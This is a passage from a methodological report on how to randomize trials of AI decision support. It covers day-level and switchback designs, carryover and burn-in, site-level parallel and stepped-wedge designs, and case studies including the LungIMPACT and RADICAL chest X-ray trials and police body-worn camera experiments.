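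The protocol also covers contamination through the staff. The researchers thought it unlikely that radiographers would lean too heavily on the AI on days with alerts and be extra vigilant on days without them, but they planned to check by counting how often radiographers acted on an X-ray and reviewing cases in which the AI and the report disagreed. The published figures show little sign of a difference in behaviour. Patients had 88 same-day CT scans on priority days and 84 on the other days. Within 72 hours, the counts were 241 and 236. These numbers also depend on scanner availability, so they are a weak test of vigilance.

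#### What the schedule did to the reporting times

The 13-hour gain in reporting time probably overstates what permanent prioritization would achieve. Half of the X-rays from days without alerts were still unread after 47 hours, by which time the next working day had often begun. If that day had alerts, its flagged X-rays could be read before the ones still waiting. This would make reporting for days without alerts slower than if the trust never prioritized any X-rays.

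The spread of the times supports this suspicion. Reordering a list can't shorten the average wait unless somebody reads more X-rays. Yet a quarter of reports arrived within 6.6 hours on priority days, compared with 15.8 on other days, and three quarters arrived within 93.1 hours, compared with 99. Either some X-rays waited longer, perhaps those from other days, those outside the trial or a few that were reported very late, or the alerts led staff to read more. Comparing the arms can't separate these explanations.

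This bias makes the main result more convincing. If the trial exaggerated the gain in reporting time and patients still did not get a faster diagnosis, a smaller gain would probably not have sped up diagnosis either.

#### How the researchers treated days in the statistics

The LungIMPACT protocol gives two sample size calculations, and neither allows for clustering by day. Both assume a median of 63 days to diagnosis and a reduction of 10 days. According to the protocol's text, 265 cancers per arm would give 95% power, but a table in the same protocol lists 567 per arm for 80% power and 759 for 90%. The trial ended with 558 cancers in total, which meets the target in the text. Judging by the table, though, that gave it only about an even chance of detecting a 10-day reduction.

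The researchers had planned a larger trial, with 150,000 X-rays from eight trusts in 12 months, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023). They later moved the end of recruitment from April to December 2024.

For the final analysis, the statistician compared the logarithms of the times with a two-sided t-test, which treats every patient as a separate random assignment. Woznitza and colleagues describe no adjustment for day or trust. Patients who come on the same day share the same readers and backlog, so correct intervals would be wider than the published ones, by an amount that depends on the outcome.

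Leicester alone produced 50,059 X-rays, at least 130 per working day, so clustering by day could matter a lot for reporting times there. Still, the interval for reporting time would reach 1 only if clustering inflated the variance almost 50-fold. Even at Leicester's volume, this would require more than a third of the variance in reporting times to lie between days. Clustering matters much less for diagnoses, because even Leicester had only about one lung cancer patient a day.

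An adjustment could only widen the intervals, so it would not make any of the null results significant. The published interval for time to diagnosis already runs from roughly 8 days faster to 7 days slower, so LungIMPACT gives good evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a reduction of a week.

### Officers or shifts: the dispute over police cameras

Police researchers have had the same argument about whether to randomize people or periods. Many departments bought body-worn cameras hoping that officers and citizens would behave better on film. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports the largest trial at the time, which randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC to a camera group (1,189) or a control group (1,035). Over the following seven months, officers with cameras had slightly more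 recorded uses of force (74 more per 1,000 officers a year, standard error 87) and slightly more complaints (57 more, standard error 41). Chance could explain both differences, and the cameras had no clear effect on any other outcome.

Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman (2018), in *Preventing treatment spillover contamination in criminological field experiments*, argue that this design could not have found an effect. Officers often patrol in pairs, and calls that lead to force or complaints tend to draw several of them. A control officer standing next to a colleague with a camera is also filmed. Citing an earlier version of the Washington report, they say that an officer with a camera was present at 70% of the calls that control officers attended.

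In the journal version, Yokum and colleagues give different proportions. About a third of calls drew only control officers, a third only camera officers and a third a mixture, so about half of the calls with a control officer also had a camera officer. They also found no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras arrived. If cameras had improved everybody's conduct, including control officers', both groups should have improved.

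That check is a reasonable answer, though something else could have raised complaints at the same time and hidden a fall. The kind of contamination Ariel and colleagues describe shrinks a difference without reversing it, so it can't explain why the camera group had more complaints and more uses of force. But it makes a null result less informative. The 95% interval for uses of force extends to a reduction of about 97 per 1,000 officers a year, and if half the control group's work was contaminated, the true reduction could be twice that.

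Ariel and colleagues prefer to randomize shifts, so that every officer on duty wears a camera or none does. As long as the two kinds of shift don't overlap, this prevents calls where only some of the officers have cameras. It also provides many units from few people. They calculate that a trial of 1,000 shifts can detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations and needs only 60 officers, whereas a trial that randomizes about 128 officers would probably miss any effect below 0.5.

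When shifts are randomized, the same officers work in both arms, and Yokum and colleagues criticise earlier trials for this. Ariel and colleagues concede the point and call the shift a "least worst option", but defend it on two grounds. First, an officer without a camera faces less risk of exposure, whatever happened on yesterday's shift, so the arms still differ. Second, any carryover should make control shifts more like camera shifts, so if a trial finds a difference, the true difference is, if anything, larger.

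The second argument depends on the direction of the carryover. It may hold for officers who become more polite when wearing a camera and stay that way without it. It fails when exposure makes people worse in the control condition, as with reviewers who lose skill at unassisted work, because the trial then overstates the gain. Ariel and colleagues also point out that most shift trials found significant effects, and they attribute the exceptions to poor implementation. Their position is hard to test because it attributes null results to the police department when shifts are randomized and to the design when officers are.

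Evidence from other cities shows that both kinds of contamination deserve concern. *Contagious Accountability* pools seven shift-randomized trials with 1,847 officers and 4,264 shifts, and reports that complaints fell 93% from before the trials to after. This comparison doesn't use the randomization, so the fall could mean that officers behaved on shifts without cameras as they did on shifts with them, or that something unrelated changed in the same months. Braga and colleagues measured spillover in Boston, where officers were randomized. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, control officers who worked in districts with cameras had 38.3% fewer complaints than matched officers in districts without any. The matched officers were not part of the randomization, so other differences between districts may explain some of the gap. College of Policing's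 *Body-worn cameras*, a summary of a review of 30 studies, reports that studies with less contamination between arms were more likely to find that cameras reduced arrests.

How far this carries over to human review depends on how many people handle each case. The objection to randomizing officers is strong because several of them attend one call, which mixes treatment and control. Randomizing reviewers causes no such mixing at the benefits agency, where one caseworker decides each claim. It would cause mixing in a panel, in a clinic where two radiologists read every mammogram, or in an office where a senior colleague countersigns each refusal. Trials in those settings should randomize the whole team or the whole day.

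### Weekdays and staffing

The example agency has only 20 days, so an unlucky draw can distort the comparison between arms. If it picks any ten days at random, there is a one in three chance that all four dates of some weekday end up in the same arm. Suppose Monday's claims are harder because they pile up over the weekend, and reviewers get 14% of them wrong but only 9% on other days. An arm with all four Mondays would have an error rate of 11% and the other arm 9%, a 2-point gap unrelated to the intervention.

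The agency can prevent this by drawing separately for each weekday, so that each arm gets two Mondays, two Tuesdays and so on. It should do the same for other days it expects to be unusual, such as those after benefit payments. It cannot foresee illness, but it can record how many reviewers worked each day. It should fix the staff roster before the draw, because otherwise managers may put more people on days when they expect the work to be slow.

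Holding every day to the number of claims that the day with the fewest staff can handle would also even out the workload, but it would leave some staff time unused on other days. *Incorporating therapist capacity, availability and turnover in trials of therapist-delivered interventions* (2026) describes the same problem in medical trials when every therapist's caseload is held to the smallest capacity among them.

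### Schedules that staff can foresee

Reviewers who know which arm tomorrow is in can put off a difficult claim until the software is on, or rush it through today. Ariel and colleagues describe a Minneapolis experiment that randomly assigned how police handled domestic violence. When officers could predict the next assignment, they treated the case differently.

Balanced schedules are easier to predict. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff and patients during LungIMPACT, describes block randomization of "five days per fortnight". If this means five days with alerts in every ten weekdays, anyone who kept count could be certain of the last 1.7 days of each fortnight on average. This probably did little harm in LungIMPACT, since patients walked in when it suited them and the software sent its alerts automatically. The agency's weekday-by-weekday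 draw is more vulnerable to prediction. Once two Mondays have been in one arm, the remaining Mondays must be in the other. On average, staff could be sure of 6 or 7 of the 20 days in advance, compared with about 2 if the agency had drawn any ten days regardless of weekday. Doubling the length of the trial, with four dates of each weekday in each arm, cuts the predictable share from a third to a fifth.

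The agency can also keep the balancing rule secret and have the software reveal the arm each morning. Staff will still notice patterns, so it helps if the software fixes each claim's arm on the day the claim arrives. A reviewer who guesses the next day's arm then gains nothing by holding a claim back.

### Cases held over to the next day

Fixing a claim's arm on arrival causes a problem when the claim is decided on a later day. If the software shows or hides recommendations according to the current day's arm, a claim that arrived on a day without recommendations may be reviewed on a day with them. The analyst should still count it in the arm of its arrival day, because reviewers choose which claims to postpone and could influence the arms if claims were counted by day of decision.

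Claims that are held over dilute the measured effect. Suppose reviewers hold over 10% of claims and half of those are then reviewed under the other arm. Then 5% of the claims in each arm get the wrong treatment, and a true difference of 3 points shows up as 2.7. If they hold over 40%, it shows up as 1.8. The dilution is worse if the held-over claims are the difficult ones, where the software matters most.

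The software could instead keep each claim in its original arm, so that a claim from a day with recommendations always shows one. Each claim then gets its assigned treatment, but reviewers see both kinds of claim on the same day, which the agency randomized days to avoid. The mixing is slight if a tenth of claims are held over, but at 40% it approaches the mixing in a trial that randomizes cases. Longer periods put fewer claims near a switch between arms, but they leave the agency with fewer periods to compare.

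## How long each period should be and what to discard after a switch

In a switchback trial, a whole operation switches between two arms, period by period in random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2026) traces the design to studies of dairy cows' diets in the 1930s and 1940s, and online marketplaces now use it to test prices and matching rules. The length of each period and the amount of data discarded after a switch determine how much carryover from the previous period distorts the result.

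### Bias against variance

Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, give a simple formula for the bias. Suppose an arm influences outcomes with equal strength for a time h after it applies, and this lingering influence accounts for C points of the full-deployment effect. A trial of length T with M equal periods then misses part of the effect:

$$\text{missing part} = \frac{C\,M\,h}{2T}$$

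If C is 4 points and the influence lasts half a day, a 20-day trial that switches daily misses 1 point. It would miss 2 points with half-day periods and half a point with two-day periods.

Longer periods reduce bias from carryover but leave fewer periods to compare, so one unusual period can distort the comparison more. If periods differ by chance, halving their number increases the standard deviation of the estimate by about 41%. The best length depends on how long carryover lasts.

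### When the length of carryover is known

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derive the switching schedule with the smallest worst-case error for a designer who knows this length. They assume that an outcome depends only on the arms in its own period and the m periods before it, and that outcomes have an upper and a lower limit. They do not assume any pattern in how outcomes change over time.

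Their estimate uses a period only if the same arm applied in that period and in the m periods before it. It gives the remaining observations extra weight to make up for the discarded ones. This removes the carryover bias if m is right.

The best schedule tosses a fair coin once every m periods, where m is the number of periods the carryover lasts, except that the first and last blocks last 2m. Tossing more often makes unbroken runs of one arm rare, so the analyst can use less of the data, while tossing less often leaves too few independent draws. In simulations with 120 periods and m = 2, tossing a coin every period gave a squared error 28% to 32% larger than the best schedule did. Blocks of three periods were only 1% to 2% worse, so the exact schedule matters little if the blocks are about as long as the carryover.

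If the effect of an arm carries over only to the next day, m is one day. The benefits agency would toss one coin for days 1 and 2 together, one for each day from 3 to 18, and one for days 19 and 20 together. On average, the analyst could use 10.5 of the 20 days. If carryover lasts five working days, the same rule gives two tosses, each setting the arm for ten days. Half the time, both tosses would give the same arm, and the agency would have nothing to compare.

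Overestimating m is safer than underestimating it. In simulations with a true m of 2, assuming an m of 3 left the estimate unbiased but raised its variance by about 50%, while assuming an m of 1 led to underestimating the effect by a third.

Bojinov and colleagues also propose estimating m by running two trials that assume different values of m and testing whether their results differ. They recommend that each trial last more than 100 times as long as the carryover, so even a one-day carryover would need over 100 working days per trial. In their simulations with a true m of 2, the test of whether one period was enough gave a p-value of 0.35 with 120 periods and 0.037 with 2,010.

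### When carryover fades gradually

Carryover may have no clear end. Hu and Wager assume that it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each period but never quite reaches zero. Under this assumption, a standard switchback, which keeps all its data, becomes accurate slowly.

Each switch contaminates roughly the same amount of data, so with blocks of L periods the resulting bias is proportional to 1/L. A trial of length T has T/L blocks, so the variance is proportional to L/T. The squared bias, proportional to 1/L², balances the variance when L grows in proportion to T<sup>1/3</sup>. The typical error then shrinks in proportion to T<sup>−1/3</sup>, compared with T<sup>−1/2</sup> without carryover. Halving the error therefore takes a trial eight times as long with carryover and four times as long without it.

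Discarding the first b periods of each block, called a burn-in, largely solves this problem because the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as b grows. A fairly short burn-in is therefore enough even in a long trial, and the error shrinks almost as fast as T<sup>−1/2</sup>.

This result holds only if the effect is about the same in the discarded periods as in the rest. Suppose the agency discards each morning's 20 cases and keeps the afternoon's 20. If recommendations improve accuracy by 1 point in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, the trial's estimate will be 3 points, but the average over the whole day is 2.

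Hu and Wager also propose an estimate that avoids this bias. When the coin gives the same arm twice in a row, the start of the second block has no carryover from the other arm. The analyst keeps the early data from such blocks and gives them about double weight, to stand in for the early data discarded after switches. The error again shrinks almost as fast as T<sup>−1/2</sup>, even if the effect varies over time.

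A test of these methods simulated a ride-sharing service over 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds each and measured the company's profit under two rules for assigning drivers.

| Data discarded after a switch | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 |
| First 800 seconds of every block | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 |
| First 1,600 seconds of every block | 0.16 | 2.88 | 8.26 |
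| First 800 seconds, but only where the arm changed | 0.40 | 2.75 | 7.66 |

Discarding a fifth of the data as burn-in removed most of the bias and barely raised the standard error. Doubling the burn-in reduced the bias further but increased the total error. Without a burn-in, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 78% of runs, compared with 92% for a burn-in of 800 seconds. In another simulation, of a system in which the effects of past states fade slowly, the intervals without a burn-in never contained the true effect.

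### Using past data and random durations

Xiong and colleagues chose a schedule by simulating trials on a ride-sharing company's past data. They used 149 earlier experiments to estimate how an effect develops in the 56 minutes after a switch. The effect changed sign in 68% of the resulting curves. A price rise, for example, may deter riders at first and then attract drivers, which shortens waiting times. The researchers then added such effects to two-week stretches of past data and compared candidate schedules over 500 draws.

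The best schedule had periods of random length averaging 112 minutes, and its second week was the mirror image of the first. Its mean squared error was 33% lower than that of the company's usual 56-minute periods. Balancing the two weeks helped most, followed by the average period length, and the exact switching times mattered least.

The benefits agency probably has no earlier trials to learn from, but it can test each candidate schedule on its ordinary records. It can apply the schedule to past months in which nothing switched and measure the false difference it produces between the arms.

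A regular schedule can produce such false differences. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-sharing company that alternates arms every hour. The hour from 8 to 9 a.m. then falls in the same arm every day, so the analyst may mistake the morning rush for a treatment effect. Tossing a coin for each block prevents this, but Hu shows that a different rule has a smaller worst-case error.

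Under this rule, the chance of a switch depends on how long the current arm has been running. If carryover lasts for a time m, the arm has about a 17% chance of ending within the first m and, if it is still running, about a 59% chance of ending within each further m. This cuts the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with tossing a coin every m, so a trial could reach the same accuracy in about two-thirds the time. Random durations alone don't produce this gain. When Hu kept the chance of switching constant, the worst-case bound was slightly higher than for coin tosses.

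The calculation assumes that the designer knows m and can switch at any moment. An agency that can only switch overnight would have to round the durations to whole days and would probably gain less.

An organisation with several offices can also give each its own schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes balanced designs of this kind that also allow for carryover. If two of the agency's four offices are in each arm every day, a sudden rush of difficult claims affects both arms. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a design that also balances the arms at each switch on the units' earlier outcomes. The agency could do this for processing times, which it knows by evening, but not for errors that auditors find weeks later. Separate schedules also bring back contamination between offices if the offices share a queue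 or a fraud team.

### Whether these results fit reviewers

In ride-sharing systems, the effects of earlier actions fade quickly. In Hu and Wager's simulator, most rides end within 4,000 to 6,000 seconds, and the driver is then free. Their model explicitly excludes systems in which the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. It may therefore not cover a reviewer who has learned from the recommendations which documents to check, or has lost the habit of checking them.

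The agency also has far fewer periods, with 20 days compared to the 336 periods in a two-week ride-sharing trial that switches hourly. Formulas for how errors shrink in long trials are therefore of little use for estimating the agency's own error. It can still calculate how much bias daily switching would remove if reviewers' trust fades at a given speed.

In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the long-run bias of a case-randomized trial is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, or −4 points in the earlier example. The extension of their model to whole days below is original to this report.

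Suppose the agency tosses a coin for each block of L consecutive cases, and a share p of blocks get recommendations. Let r be the reviewer's memory per case, written as ρ in the earlier formula for the running score of past exposure. This score is 1 under permanent full deployment, and the bias depends on how far below 1 it is on the assisted cases.

Each toss is independent of the earlier ones, so the score averages p when an assisted block begins. The gap to full exposure at that point is 1 − p. Every assisted case multiplies the gap by r, and by the j-th case of the block the reviewer has seen j − 1 of them. The gap is then

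$$(1-p)\,r^{\,j-1}$$

Averaging over the L cases of the block gives

$$\frac{1-p}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} r^{\,j-1} = (1-p)\,\frac{1-r^{L}}{L(1-r)}$$

Each unit of this gap costs (2μ − 1)β in measured accuracy, as it does when the agency randomizes cases. The bias is therefore

$$\text{bias} = -(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta \times \frac{1-r^{L}}{L(1-r)}$$

With L = 1 the last factor is 1, and the formula becomes the one for single cases. If the analyst drops the first b cases of each block, the average runs only over the later cases, and the factor becomes

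$$\frac{r^{b}\,(1-r^{L-b})}{(L-b)(1-r)}$$

Hu and Wager's upper limit on carryover bias for a much more general system contains the same term r<sup>b</sup>/((L − b)(1 − r)).

The agency's reviewers decide 40 cases a day, so L = 40 for daily switching. With r = 0.95, the factor is 0.44, and the bias shrinks from −0.04 to −0.017. Dropping the first 20 cases of each day shrinks it further, to about −0.009. With r = 0.999, the factor is 0.98, and the bias is still −0.039. The table gives the bias in percentage points for four speeds of forgetting.

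| Memory per case (r) | Influence halves in | Randomizing cases | Randomizing days | Days, first 20 cases dropped | Randomizing weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 cases | −4.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | 14 cases | −4.0 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.99 | 69 cases | −4.0 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 cases | −4.0 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.6 |

These figures hold only if a coin toss decides the arm for each period. If the agency strictly alternates the arms, every assisted day follows an unassisted one, so reviewers start each assisted day having had less exposure recently. With r = 0.95, this raises the bias from daily switching from 1.7 points to 3.1.

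The formula also uses the number of cases and ignores the hours between them. If a night's sleep weakens the previous day's influence, daily switching works better than the table shows. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that sleep has this effect.

#### What daily switching cures

Daily switching removes most of the carryover that fades within a few dozen cases, such as reviewers' wish to decide neighbouring cases alike. It also removes carryover from workload, unless work is held over to the next day, as some of LungIMPACT's X-rays were.

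Slower changes in trust and skill mostly persist after a switch. Even discarding the first half-day of each period hardly helps, because reviewers forget little in 20 cases. Longer periods would help, but they would make the trial too long for the agency. With r = 0.99, each period would have to last ten working days to bring the bias below 1 point, and a trial with 20 periods would last 40 weeks. With r = 0.999, each period would have to last about 100 working days.

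Weekly periods would fit into the 20 days but would leave only four units. With two weeks in each arm, there are six possible schedules, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance, in one direction or the other, in a third of the draws.

Slow forgetting also limits what any 20-day trial can show. With r = 0.999, a reviewer who gets a recommendation on every case reaches only 55% of full exposure after 800 cases. Randomizing reviewers doesn't solve this, because the trial still measures the effect of only one month's use.

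### Setting the schedule

The agency should first estimate r in a pilot. It can show a few reviewers recommendations for two weeks, hide them for a varying number of cases, then show them again and record how often the reviewers follow them. If the extra agreement from past exposure halves after h cases without recommendations, then r = 0.5<sup>1/h</sup>. If it halves after two days, or 80 cases, r is about 0.991. Daily switching would then remove only 15% of the bias, and the agency should choose another unit. A small pilot will give only a rough estimate, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat longer half-life than the estimated one.

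The schedule has to balance weekdays across arms without letting staff work out the next day's arm. Mirrored weeks worked well for Xiong and colleagues, but any reviewer who noticed the pattern could predict the whole second week. Randomly drawing exactly two dates of each weekday for each arm is less predictable, but staff could still know the arm in advance on six or seven days out of 20 (see the section on randomizing days).

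A looser rule works better. The statistician lists every schedule that gives each arm ten days and never puts all four dates of a weekday in the same arm, then draws one at random. There are 122,976 of these schedules, compared with 7,776 under the exact rule, and staff could be sure of the arm in advance on only two or three days. Some weekdays will have three dates in one arm and one in the other, so the analyst should also adjust for the weekday.

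Reviewers may still guess a switch and act on it early. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a test for such anticipation, separate from its test for carryover. With so few days, the agency can't expect either test to detect small effects, so keeping the switches secret remains the better protection.

Switches should happen at shift changes. A reviewer who loses the software in the middle of a claim decides it partly in each arm, and the gap between shifts gives some of the previous arm's influence time to fade. If different people staff the morning and afternoon shifts, the agency can randomize each shift separately, which doubles the number of periods while keeping each reviewer in one arm per day. This doesn't work if the morning shift leaves unfinished claims for the afternoon.

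The agency should specify the burn-in period in the protocol before the trial starts. Hu and Wager plot the estimated effect against the length of the burn-in and choose the length at which the estimate stops changing. They advise using data from an earlier experiment for this, because choosing the burn-in and estimating the effect from the same data can make the confidence intervals wrong. The analyst can also report results for other burn-ins as a check.

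The same burn-in should apply every day, even when the arm did not change overnight. If the analyst drops mornings only on days when the arm has switched, an arm with longer unbroken runs keeps more of its morning claims. The arms would then differ in their mix of morning and afternoon claims, unless the analyst reweights the data as Hu and Wager do.

A burn-in of 20 cases discards half of the agency's data, or 9,600 of 19,200 cases. The loss of precision is smaller than the loss of data if cases decided on the same day resemble each other, because precision then depends more on the number of days than on the number of cases. The burn-in is worthwhile if the pilot shows that influence fades within a day, but if it shows that influence lasts several days, the agency would discard half its cases and keep nearly all of the bias.

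## Randomizing sites

When the agency randomizes days, the same people work in both arms, so what they learn over time affects both. If it randomizes offices, each office stays in one arm for months, and its staff's habits, advice and spare time affect only that office. But the agency has only four offices, so it should randomize them only when it can't answer the question by randomizing a smaller unit.

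If reviewers in an office settle hard claims together, for example at a morning meeting, randomizing reviewers would mix the arms, as it did when police officers in different arms attended the same calls. Learning can also rule out smaller units. Ranta, Dovey and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy and safety of a TIA/stroke electronic support tool (FASTEST) trial*, planned to randomize general practices in New Zealand instead of patients, to limit how much doctors would apply what they learned from the software to patients in the control arm.

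Other interventions change a whole workplace. Heagerty and DeLong's *Cluster Randomized Trials* gives the example of comparing 12-hour nursing shifts with 8-hour ones, which a hospital could hardly arrange patient by patient. An agency that rewrites its rules on who may approve a claim has the same problem. It could randomize days if it could reverse the change overnight, but if the change requires new rosters, new letters to claimants and retraining, each office can switch only once or twice.

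Trials of algorithmic assistance rarely randomize sites. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 were medical, and the examples below also come from hospitals.

### What a site trial captures

A site trial also measures the effects of reorganizing the work. Suppose an office in the automated-only arm moves its six reviewers to handling complaints. Over 20 eight-hour days, they have 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 hours. The algorithm makes 144 more errors on the office's 4,800 cases than the reviewers would have made (13% against 10%). If the reviewers correct one wrong decision for every six hours they spend on complaints, they correct 160, and the office ends up with 16 fewer errors than under full review.

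A trial that has reviewers decide every case but uses only half of their decisions would measure only the 144 extra errors. If the agency randomized reviewers, the freed staff could handle complaints, but the complaints would come from claimants in both arms, so both arms would benefit.

The same trial would also record losses, such as experienced reviewers who resign or teams that take weeks to find useful work. These effects take time to appear, so a site trial should usually last months instead of the agency's 20 days.

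### The parallel design

The agency records each office's error rate for a few months, then randomly picks two offices to receive the intervention. Both start on the same date, and the other two carry on as before until the trial ends.

Because both arms run through the same months, a change that affects every office equally cancels out when the arms are compared. An analyst who compares the intervention offices only with their own past can mistake such a change for an effect of the software. Suppose their error rate falls from 12% to 10% after the software arrives, while the rate in the control offices falls from 12% to 10.5% because the agency has simplified its claim form. The analyst would attribute a fall of 2 percentage points to the software, but subtracting the control offices' fall leaves half a point. This subtraction assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount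 without the software. When each arm has two offices, a single new manager can make that assumption false.

Without control sites, researchers have to argue that nothing else changed. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* describes a tool that a stroke network switched on across its whole region at once. Work became faster, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group but say that the network made no other region-wide change in that period.

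#### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a parallel trial in China. In 38 hospitals, software analysed the brain scans of patients with ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery), classified the likely cause and recommended treatment. Another 39 hospitals gave their usual care. The trial enrolled 21,603 patients between January 2021 and June 2023.

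Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the software hospitals and 3.9% in the others had a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or a vascular death). The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Treating every patient as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly 0.64 to 0.86, because it would ignore the similarity between patients in the same hospital. A separate hospital-level analysis also found a reduction of about 1 percentage point.

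The result for quality of care is less certain. Hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended items of care, and the others delivered 89.8% (odds ratio 1.21, interval 1.17 to 1.26). That interval is probably much too narrow, because it is almost exactly what you get by treating all 163,110 items as independent.

Better delivery of these items also can't easily explain the whole fall in vascular events. Hospitals using the software omitted 8.6% of items and the others omitted 10.2%, a 16% reduction in omissions. Even if omissions caused every new event and all mattered equally, this reduction would prevent about 16% of events, but the observed fall was 26%. The remainder could come from better treatment choices that the measures do not count, from chance, or from differences between the hospitals. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke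 care* reports the researchers' warning that care patterns and later outpatient care may have influenced the findings.

The trial was also open-label, so staff knew which arm they were in, which may have affected which events they recorded. Recording a death takes less judgement, and deaths did not differ significantly between the arms. Doctors in the software hospitals were trained to use the system, so the trial estimates the combined effect of the software and the training. To separate the two, an agency would have to train the control offices as well.

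### The stepped wedge

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts in the old arm, and the sites switch to the new one at different times, in random order. This design suits an agency that has already decided to adopt a system but can't install it everywhere at once. In a five-month trial with four offices, all four work without the software in month 1. One office, drawn at random, starts using it in month 2, another in month 3, and so on until all four have it in month 5.

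In this design, later months always include more offices with the software. If the software does nothing but a simpler claim form lowers errors by half a point each month, a comparison that ignores the month will make the software appear to reduce errors.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the software | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Error rate in every office | 12.0% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

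The ten office-months without the software average 11.5% and the ten with it average 10.5%, so a simple comparison finds a 1-point improvement that does not exist. Comparing offices within the same month gives the right answer, which is zero. The usual analysis does this with a model in which office j has an error rate in month t of

$$Y_{jt} = \alpha_j + \beta_t + \theta X_{jt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

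Here α is the office's usual level, β is the effect of the month on all offices, X is 1 if the office has the software and 0 otherwise, θ is the effect of the software, and ε is chance variation.

The model assumes that each month affects all offices equally and that the software has its full effect at once and keeps it. The second assumption is doubtful for reviewers, who may need time to learn. Let e<sub>1</sub> be the effect in an office's first month with the software, e<sub>2</sub> in its second, and so on. For this schedule, fitting the model by ordinary least squares gives, on average,

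$$\hat\theta = e_1 + 0.3\,e_2 - 0.1\,e_3 - 0.2\,e_4$$

If the software improves accuracy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in successive months, the estimate is 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 points, smaller than the effect in any month. If the benefit fades from 3 points to 2, 1 and 0, the estimate is 3.5, larger than the effect in any month. The long-term effects get negative weights because the model compares offices that have just started using the software with offices that have had it for months. It then treats the continued improvement in the offices that started earlier as a calendar trend and subtracts it.

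The analyst can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each month since an office switched. But only one office reaches its fourth month with the software, and by then every office has it, so the estimate that matters most for full deployment is the least certain.

A stepped-wedge trial also needs a rule for classifying patients who arrive in the weeks around each site's switch. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports such a trial at four stroke centres in Houston, where software alerted staff to large blocked arteries. Of 243 patients, 131 arrived before the software was introduced, 103 after and 9 during a transition. The main analysis counted those nine as unexposed, which would make a real effect look slightly smaller if staff were already using the alerts.

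#### RADICAL

*Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung (RADICAL)* (Duncan, McConnachie and colleagues, 2024) describes a stepped-wedge trial in the Glasgow area of qXR, the chest X-ray software whose alerts LungIMPACT switched on and off by day. The software flags X-rays with features of cancer so that radiologists read them first. Qure.ai, which makes qXR, helped fund its introduction, and Qure.ai employees co-wrote the protocol, while the Scottish Government funded the evaluation.

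*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health board divided its nine hospitals into three sectors, which started using qXR two months apart. The board takes over 76,000 outpatient chest X-rays a year. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Radiograph Accelerated Detection and Identification of Cancer in the Lung (RADICAL)*, adds that a computer randomized the order of the sectors and that each had a 30-day implementation period. The primary outcome is the time from a suspicious X-ray to a decision on whether to recommend a CT scan.

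Three sectors can start in only six orders, so a test based purely on the random order can't give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17), however well the software works. A statistical model can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming how much sectors vary from month to month for reasons other than the software.

The two-month steps also leave only four months, between the first switch and the last, when some sectors had qXR and others didn't. The board would normally take about 25,000 X-rays in that time. X-rays from before and after this period help measure how the sectors usually differ, but they can't separate the software's effect from other changes over time.

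Results on effectiveness are not yet available. University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that 87,000 X-rays have been evaluated and four papers are being written, but it gives no estimate of the effect on waiting times. Steel and colleagues interviewed 16 staff before the software arrived and 14 of them afterwards. The staff reported that qualifying patients got CT scans within a few days and that fewer suspicious X-rays sat in the backlog, but interviews can't show how much of this the software caused.

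### What the two qXR trials could detect

| | LungIMPACT | RADICAL |
|---|---|---|
| What chance assigned | Weekdays, separately at five hospital trusts | The order in which three sectors started |
| Old arm | Readers see qXR's markings but get no alerts | Usual care |
| New arm | The same markings, plus alerts for abnormal X-rays | qXR, flags for suspected cancer and a changed route to CT |
| X-rays | 93,326 analysed | 87,000 evaluated |
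| Best suited to detect | Small effects of reading order | Large effects of the whole package |

LungIMPACT deliberately kept the patient's route the same in both arms. This isolated a 13-hour gain in reporting time but meant the trial could not show what qXR adds to a hospital that has never had it. RADICAL could, in principle, include the benefit of reorganized work. In Glasgow, staff began recalling patients for quick CT scans, and radiographers could leave a flagged case in a box at the reporting room instead of interrupting a busy radiologist.

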